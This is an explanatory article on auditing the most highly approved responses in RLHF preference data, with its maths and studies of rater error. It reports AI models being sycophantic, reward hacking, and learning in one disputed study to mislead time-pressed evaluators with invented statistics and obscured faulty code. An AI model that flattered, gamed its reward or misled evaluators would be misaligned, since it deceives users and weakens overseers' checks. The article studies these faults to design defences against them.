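# Using high rater approval as a trigger for extra scrutiny in preference data

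## What preference data is and what the proposal asks

Preference data records how people judged an AI model's responses, such as which of two answers they liked better, how many points they gave an answer, or whether they pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Once a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, AI companies use this data to train it into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, usually through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The technique suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity, because people can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write a good one.

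People sometimes like an answer because it flatters them or only looks right, and a model trained on their judgments can learn to flatter as well as to be useful. One proposed remedy is to treat very high approval as a reason to look at a response again. This proposal draws on related findings and on partial implementations of its pieces, but it is not an established practice.

### How judgments become a reward

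Raters supply the judgments, many of them for pay. A paid rater works from written guidelines, reads a prompt with two responses, and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the mark to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some projects instead ask raters to score a single response from 1 to 5.

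Ordinary users supply judgments in passing, by giving a thumbs up or down, reacting with an emoji or choosing between two answers shown side by side. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The hearts clustered in companionable chat, recommendations and help with personal writing, which are a small and fairly specific part of what people use a chatbot for. Users also often left a heart to end a conversation warmly. Developers also use AI models as raters in place of people. According to Lambert, it is not known how much of the data behind the latest models comes from AI raters and how much from people.

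Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. But Lambert points out that the "chosen" response in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Lambert also asks, in a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. The prompt's author is the person an answer can flatter. But long conversations are hard to collect any other way, since somebody has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

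Human raters cannot keep up with all the responses a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to their judgments. This is usually a second language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, r, as a prediction of how much raters would like a given response to a given prompt. The standard link between those numbers and raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

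P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, while a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made, without using the raters' reasons. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

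The formula simplifies even what raters like. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that raters differ, neither of which fits a single scale. Heart reactions come without a second response to compare, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability of a heart instead. A rating, a win margin, a reaction rate and a reward model's prediction are all approval scores, numbers for how much somebody liked a response or probably would like it.

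Optimization comes last. The language model receives a prompt and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The model as it stood before this step is the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

maximize E[r] − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

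E[r] is the average reward of the new policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. A response that is now ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 each time it appears. A larger β makes the KL penalty smaller, so the model moves further towards whatever scores highest. Developers want some penalty because a reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those raters saw, and a model that drifts far enough will write things no rater judged.

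In practice r often combines several scores. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an over-flattering update to GPT-4o. The post lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company's reward signals cover. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then added the heart prediction at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

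A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the base policy generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimization, because the selected response tends to have a higher reward.

Some training methods skip parts of this process. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so a misjudged pair can still train the model toward the worse answer. In much of mathematics and programming, a checker can test the answer without anyone's approval. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human feedback because they cover only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

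### Reward hacking, sycophancy and warranted agreement

Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a houseplant subscription. Each box sells for $30 a month and costs $24 for the plant and packaging and $11 for postage. The user says the plan feels ready for investors. One response calls it impressive and carefully thought through, and offers to draft the pitch. Another points out that every box loses $5, so more subscribers would mean bigger losses, and suggests a price above $35. The user is fond of the plan and puts a heart on the flattering response.

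That response is sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the response shifts towards the cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. The houseplant user hoped the plan was ready, and the response agreed without mentioning the loss of $5 a box. Warmth alone would not have met the test, so the corrective response could have opened with a kind word about the idea without being sycophantic.

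Now suppose the user returns with a price of $42 and asks whether the box makes money. The answer "Yes, $7 a box before advertising" also agrees with the user, but this is warranted agreement because the facts support it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes the same distinction for factual claims, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is wrong.

Praise is harder to sort than agreement, because how much of it people have earned depends on who they are and what they did. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure the praise in a response, subtract the amount the occasion warrants, and count only the excess. The warranted amount rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from them. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but is excessive for an engineer who has done the same. By this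 measure, 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to check a compliment against. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, though. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled exchanges for excessive praise reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

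The approval score shows none of this, so a heart on the flattering review and a heart on the $7 answer are identical entries in the data. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes a related criticism of single sycophancy scores, which measure how much a model agrees with users but not why.

The loss in each case is a missed defect, meaning a fault that the original rater did not notice or did not count against the response. If enough hearts like this one enter the data, the reward model will score praise highly for its own sake, and the optimized model will open its reviews of business plans with praise regardless of what the plans contain. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was supposed to measure. Reward hacking can also happen without flattery. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for predicted hearts, their model began closing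 its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### The proposal

The proposal is to check any response whose approval is above some threshold before giving it its full reward. The rule that selects these responses is the trigger, which might select every response in the top 1% of predicted reward. The check is the audit, a more careful look by a judge who knows more than the original rater or has better tools. For the houseplant plan, the judge could be an accountant, or an AI model with a calculator and instructions to work through the costs. A response that passes keeps its full reward, and one that fails gets a reward that reflects what the audit found. Responses below the threshold go into training as before.

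In the example, both the flattering review and the $7 answer might be popular enough to set off the trigger. The review should fail the audit and the $7 answer should pass. A good response that the trigger or the audit marks as suspect is a false flag, and the proposal has to keep false flags rare and limit the harm each one does.

Under the proposal, a sound response that scored 5 keeps its 5, and high approval only delays the reward while the response is checked. People easily mistake this for a penalty on popular responses, which would steer the model towards answers people like only moderately. For example, if a rule took 2 points off any reward above 4, a response that scored 5 would end up with 3, less than one that scored 3.9.

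The proposal also does not ask developers to ignore raters, though there is a case for trusting them less than developers do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many judgments in preference data, especially on questions of value, do not express a real preference. They show that dropping the least consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But they accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and they want to keep RLHF and test the data that goes into it. Their tests would also miss the houseplant case, because the user did prefer the flattering review and might well prefer it again next month, in any wording. An audit is meant for preferences like this one, which are genuine but rest on a mistake.

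The proposal seems perverse because it treats approval, which developers set out to collect, as grounds for suspicion. It also runs against the usual advice on where to spend money on extra judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information that one more comparison gives about raters' tastes scales with p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one response wins. That factor is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues accordingly point out that comparisons with near-certain outcomes provide little information. But that advice applies when the goal is to learn what raters like. If the worry is that raters like the wrong thing, collecting more of their judgments won't resolve it, and a lopsided result may be where an independent check is worth paying for.

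Whether the extra scrutiny is worthwhile depends on two claims. The first is that missed defects are more common in the responses raters like most than in the rest. Flattery would have this effect if it both raised approval and hid faults. Testing the claim requires auditing responses at every level of approval and comparing the rates of missed defects.

The other claim is about damage, and it can hold even if the claim about frequency fails. Suppose that, of 1,000 responses, 2% of the best-liked hundred have a missed defect, against 5% of the other nine hundred. The nine hundred then contain 45 of the 47 defective responses, so they are the better place to look if the only aim is to find defects. But training does not weight all responses equally. If the top hundred carry 80% of the weight, spread evenly among them, their two defective responses carry 1.6% of the total, while the other 45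 together carry 1.0%. Auditing the top hundred would then remove more bad influence than auditing the other nine hundred.

Those figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 80%. The mechanism behind it has some theoretical basis, since Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes a fault more common when it is overrepresented among high-reward responses. Whether that condition holds depends on what the base policy writes and how the reward model scores it, so it can hold for one fault, such as flattery, and fail for another, such as bad arithmetic. If neither claim held for a given fault, auditing the same number of responses at random would be a better use of the money.

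## How often human raters approve of wrong or flattering answers

Rechecking well-liked responses makes sense only if raters let a fair number of faults through. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers showed people answers with known errors. People often approved of these answers, at least when the answers were persuasive and the judges were short of time. Researchers have also examined existing preference data to see what the preferred responses have in common. A study of more than 40,000 real examples, from October 2026, found only a weak preference for agreeable responses, and this preference was often strongest where the facts supported the agreement.

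### Persuasive answers to common misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health fads and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers prepared three replies. A plain correction told the user only that the claim was wrong, a helpful correction also explained why, and a sycophantic reply agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. The researchers generated the sycophantic reply with a Claude model, using best-of-N sampling with N set at 4,096.

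They then scored all three replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic reply, which defended the false claim with a good explanation, scored higher than the unexplained plain correction on 95% of the misconceptions. This partly reflects an unequal comparison, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096, while people wrote the plain corrections without any such selection. The helpful correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

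Five crowd-workers also compared each sycophantic reply with the helpful correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers counted the votes individually and by majority, and suggest that pooling more people's judgments could improve a reward model. Pooling helps more with mistakes that raters make independently than with a falsehood that fools most of them.

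The crowd-workers could not check facts online or by any other means. They also had no stake in the answer, since none of them had stated the misconception. The researchers expected this to make the workers' judgments more reliable than those of a user who believed the claim. So when the workers chose wrong answers, it was because the answers were persuasive and not because they flattered the workers.

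### Judging with only a few minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the model which wrote the sycophantic replies had been instructed to deceive people. To test whether ordinary training would teach a model to mislead people without being told to, they compared people's judgments of two small models before and after RLHF.

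One model chose between two answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage, but few people could read all of it in that time. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

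They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

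| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

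Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the rise. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading questions, more of them said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer, while on programs the increase was mostly at 75%. However, the pay scheme for programs discouraged evaluators from answering that they were unsure, and the researchers warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

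The evaluators were still trying. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a student wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. It used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals, and an evaluator wrote, "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

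The finding that training caused this is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, including truncated inputs. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading questions with the Chatbot Arena reward, and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, wrote that Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

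The critique weakens the "before" figures less, because they describe how people judged the models before the disputed training. Evaluators approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers to reading questions, when guessing would have given 50%, and 30% of the faulty programs. They were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for being right. The tasks were hard, and the rates come from problems that the models failed twice, so they are probably higher than for everyday requests. But they show that a capable person with only a few minutes has a good chance of missing a fault in an answer to a difficult problem.

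### Whether real preference data rewards flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem is smaller than it looks. It examines whether the responses people preferred in three large datasets were more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and whether the agreement was warranted.

The researchers could not have people check tens of thousands of conversations, so they built an automated grader using the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The grader identifies each claim the user makes and labels it valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules combine the claim's label with the response's rating. Endorsing a valid claim is fine, failing to challenge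 a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. For the houseplant plan, the grader would presumably label the user's claim that the plan was ready for investors as invalid, and the flattering review as inappropriate agreement.

Three authors labelled 299 responses by hand to check the grader, and it matched their majority view on 275, or 92%. It flagged all 131 responses they considered inappropriately agreeable. All 24 disagreements were responses the grader flagged and the people did not, so it tends to overcount sycophancy. On a separate set of 99 harder cases, it matched the agreed judgment of five experts on 92. These are good results, but the human labels were not fully independent, because the labellers discussed their disagreements before settling on final answers.

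The researchers also had two other AI models grade many of the same responses. The share flagged for inappropriate agreement ranged from 31% to 42% depending on the model, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of graders was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The main result had the same direction with all three graders, so the differences between preferred and rejected responses are safer to rely on than the overall rate of sycophancy.

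The datasets came from different kinds of raters. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, crowd-workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. The researchers graded 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim.

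Their main measure is a win–loss margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Pairs with equal scores count for neither side. A margin of zero means the choices show no lean towards agreement, and a margin of 100 points would mean the more agreeable response was preferred every time.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin |
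|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this is warranted agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins fell to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that these results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

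An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues fits this. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which ones predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

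Sycophancy also has causes outside preference data. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, before any optimization against the reward model. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the largest effect came from placing a short profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Auditing popular responses would not directly address that effect.

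The small margins are less reassuring than they seem because most pairs could not have shown a difference. In about 80% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the grader gave both responses the same verdict on inappropriate agreement. Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 8.8%. So when exactly one response agreed inappropriately, people chose it 55% of the time, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. People did not much favour bad agreement, but these figures would be far below 50% if raters had reliably noticed it and counted it against a response.

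Raters were better at rejecting the opposite fault, wrongly challenging a valid claim. When exactly one of two Chatbot Arena responses did this, people chose that response only 26% of the time. The figures were 41% for HH-RLHF and 39% for Community Alignment. People may notice it more when a model contradicts something they know to be true than when it lets a mistake pass, or they may just dislike contradiction, right or wrong. In either case, raters are less likely to reject a flaw that pleases them than one that annoys them.

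Margins for particular kinds of conversation can also differ widely from the averages. Some users make invalid claims about morality or other people, such as when they describe a quarrel unfairly and want backing. For these claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so people there leaned slightly towards the less agreeable response. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, which may be why they rewarded agreement so much more, but the datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

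The margin also varied with what users seemed to want. In Chatbot Arena, it was −3.5 points when users made an invalid claim but invited criticism. As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting preference data by the validity of the claim, the subject and the user's openness to disagreement. That would focus extra checking where agreement is risky, whether or not the response was especially popular.

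Another important limit of their study is that they examined the labels but did not train a model on them, so it does not show how much sycophancy a margin of 2 or 23 points would produce after optimization.

### Advice, and raters who are being flattered

Many requests for advice contain no claim that a grader could mark as true or false. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a person's desired self-image. A response can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging where clear guidance would be more useful, or accepting the user's framing without question.

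They used GPT-4o to measure these behaviours in two collections of preference data: 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. In the advice collection, preferred responses validated the user more often than rejected ones (38% against 33%) and were more often indirect (58% against 54%). In HH-RLHF, validation was rare (5% against 4%), but preferred responses were again more often indirect (47% against 41%). Preferred and rejected responses accepted the user's framing about equally often in both collections. The first version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), found the same pattern in 1,404 requests for advice.

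The authors take this as evidence that preference data rewards social sycophancy. The differences are statistically significant but small. The measures also do not show whether the validation was inappropriate, and some sympathy is appropriate when, for example, someone's mother has just died.

But comparing two model responses may understate the problem. On a separate set of 3,027 advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people who answered the same questions. That 50-point gap is much larger than the 5-point gap between preferred and rejected responses. If both responses in a pair flatter the user, the rater can only choose a flattering one. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown.

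Most of these raters were also not judging responses about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants who were. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so a rater in this position gives a sincere judgment that the response itself has impaired.

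### AI models as raters

Instructions to AI raters can ask for flattery by accident, even though the raters have no personal stake in being flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with rubrics, the written criteria that an AI judge uses to score responses. From a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations, they picked 20 that looked likely to push a judge towards sycophancy, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. They then had a Claude model write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

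The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," and the one for supportiveness penalized responses that challenged the user's position. For comparison, each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

The researchers used each of the 40 rubrics to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps, then tested the copies on 3,328 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with something it should question. Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubric and 37.9% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite. The average gap between the two grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage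 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

These effects are modest, and the researchers chose the values to produce them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Results might also differ with a larger model or a different training method. Still, the experiment shows how a fault can enter the reward without a human rater causing it. Audits could have a similar problem, since an AI auditor with a rubric for supportiveness might pass the responses it is supposed to catch.

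### The defect rate among the best-liked responses

None of these findings directly shows whether missed defects are more common among the best-liked responses than among the rest. Wen and colleagues report what share of wrong outputs people approved, but a developer deciding what to audit needs to know what share of approved outputs are wrong, which can be a very different number.

Suppose people approve 70% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, people approve 350 wrong answers and 400 right ones, so 47% of the approved answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, people approve 35 wrong answers and 760 right ones, so 4.4% of the approved answers are wrong. In both cases, a larger share of the rejected answers is wrong (60% and 7%). Approved answers are more likely to be wrong than rejected ones only when people approve wrong answers more often than right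 ones.

By that test, whether approval is a good or bad sign depends on the fault. For plain factual errors, it is usually a good sign, since the crowd-workers mostly chose the helpful correction over the sycophantic reply. The clearest possible exception is the first reading experiment in the table above, where evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, worse than guessing, but that result comes from the disputed study. For inappropriate agreement, approval is a slightly bad sign in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and is almost uninformative in Community Alignment. For mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, it is a distinctly bad sign.

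This evidence compares winners and losers in general, whereas a trigger would pick out much rarer responses, such as those with the top 1% of scores. The winner of a pair may be a mediocre response compared with a worse one. Defects could become rarer as approval rises through most of the range, then more common at the very top, where responses polished to please raters would collect. Comparisons between preferred and rejected responses would miss this pattern almost entirely, because so few pairs include a top-scoring response. No published study seems to audit responses at every level of approval and report the defect rate at each. Researchers have found errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless, but these errors support using a trigger only if they are more common there than in data with middling ratings.

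The closest figure comes from another part of the misconception experiment. Sharma and colleagues told a Claude model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of these top-scored replies were sycophantic. An ideal selector that always preferred truthful replies would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because those misconceptions had no truthful reply to choose. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

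That is a very high defect rate among the top-scored replies, though it comes from a model instructed to flatter and from the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize. But selecting by reward also made sycophancy less common than it was among the model's replies in general, so an audit of randomly chosen replies would probably have found more faults than an audit of the top-scored ones.

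## Why training magnifies errors among the highest-scored responses

Training makes high-scored responses much more common and middling ones rarer, so a fault in high-scored responses spreads, while the same fault in middling ones mostly disappears. In the first section's invented example, the best-liked tenth of responses carried 80% of the weight in training. The mathematics of optimization shows when such a figure is realistic and which faults grow as a result.

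### How much weight the top responses carry

The usual training goal, maximizing reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. Each response's probability under the base policy is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but Shapira and colleagues use it to work out which behaviours optimization favours.

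The weight e^(βr) grows quickly with the reward r. Suppose β = 2. One extra point of reward then makes a response 7.4 times more likely relative to the others, and two extra points make it 55 times more likely. If the base policy's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth of its responses make up 76% of what the optimized model writes, the top 1% alone make up 37%, and the bottom half makes up about 2%. So 80% for the top tenth is a reasonable figure for fairly strong optimization.

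Best-of-N sampling also favours the highest-scored responses, even though it involves no training. Shapira and colleagues show that the method multiplies a response's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, the highest-scored response becomes 16 times as likely, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

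Suppose the top tenth of responses by score are all sycophantic and the rest are not. Best-of-N then returns a sycophantic response unless all N samples come from the other nine tenths, so the probability of returning one is 1 − 0.9^N. If the sycophantic responses are the middle tenth by score, that probability is 0.55^N − 0.45^N.

| N | Sycophantic responses fill the top tenth | Sycophantic responses fill the middle tenth |
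|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 5% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.007% |

Real faults can also occur in lower-scored responses. If 20% of the top tenth are sycophantic and 10% of the rest, the rate rises from 11% at N = 1 to 18% at N = 16. If only 5% of the top tenth are sycophantic, the rate falls to about 6% at N = 16. As N grows, the rate approaches that of the very highest-scored responses. Optimization can therefore also make a fault rarer, as it did in the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

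### When a fault becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change. Let g be 1 for a response that has the fault and 0 for one that does not. Then

change in the fault's frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance and the average are both over the base policy's responses. The fault becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that responses with the fault have a higher average weight than responses without it. For a fault in a share p of responses, the formula becomes

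change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(βr)]

where m₁ is the average weight of responses with the fault and m₀ the average weight of the rest.

Suppose 10% of the base policy's reviews of the houseplant plan flatter the user and score 3, while the other 90% point out the loss and score 1. At β = 1 the weights are 20.1 and 2.7, and the average weight is 4.5. The share of flattering reviews therefore rises by 0.09 × 17.4 / 4.5, or 35 percentage points, to 45% in the optimized model. At β = 2 the share is 86%.

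The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost never commits the fault. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge. This holds for mild optimization, but strong optimization can still spread a fairly rare fault. If only 1% of the houseplant reviews were flattering and the scores stayed the same, the flattering share would be 7% at β = 1 and 36% at β = 2.

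When β is very small, training makes a fault more common if responses with that fault score higher on average. When β is large, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the responses are corrections that all score 1, and the other half are flattering, with 99% of those scoring 0 and 1% scoring 5. Corrections average 1 and flattering responses average 0.05. At β = 0.5, the flattering share falls from 50% to 40%, but at β = 2 it is 97%, and nearly all of those responses come from the 1% that scored 5. Shapira and colleagues give the reverse example, in which a few excellent corrections outweigh flattery that scores higher on average. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore approve a reward model that leads to a flattering model under strong optimization.

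### How a small bias among raters enters the reward

Optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to comparisons between a response that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects them. Comparisons between two flattering responses, however many there are, do not change how flattery scores against correction.

For each such mixed pair, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that they choose it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly and there is unlimited data, the average of these log-odds over all the pairs equals the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting, so the reward includes the raters' full bias.

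Inappropriately agreeable responses won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, which is a log-odds of 0.20. Suppose flattery adds 0.20 to a response's reward and is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward. If 10% of the base policy's responses are flattering, the share rises to 12% at β = 1, 23% at β = 5 and 45% at β = 10. A small preference in the labels can therefore make flattery common if optimization is strong enough. Shapira and colleagues examined values of β from 1 to 100. This estimate is rough, because the Chatbot Arena pairs came from many models and flattery in real responses probably goes along with other qualities that raise or lower the score.

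Agreeing responses can win most comparisons against corrections without having a higher average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is slightly negative because the fawning ones lose so heavily. Optimization at β = 1 would still raise agreement from 50% to 57%, because it gives the fawning responses almost no weight and favors the other agreeing responses over corrections.

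Reward models also make mistakes of their own. If their probabilities for mixed pairs are off by an average of ε, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees a reward gap only as large as the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22, which removes the guarantee for a bias of 0.20, though the reward might still reflect the bias.

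Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since raters may prefer responses that match their own beliefs. They do not test this idea, and the previous section's comparison of Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF gives it only mixed support.

### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In one version, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

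On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Correcting responses scored higher on average on most prompts, which fits the finding that raters usually prefer correction. But a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the large minority of prompts where optimization would push the model towards agreement.

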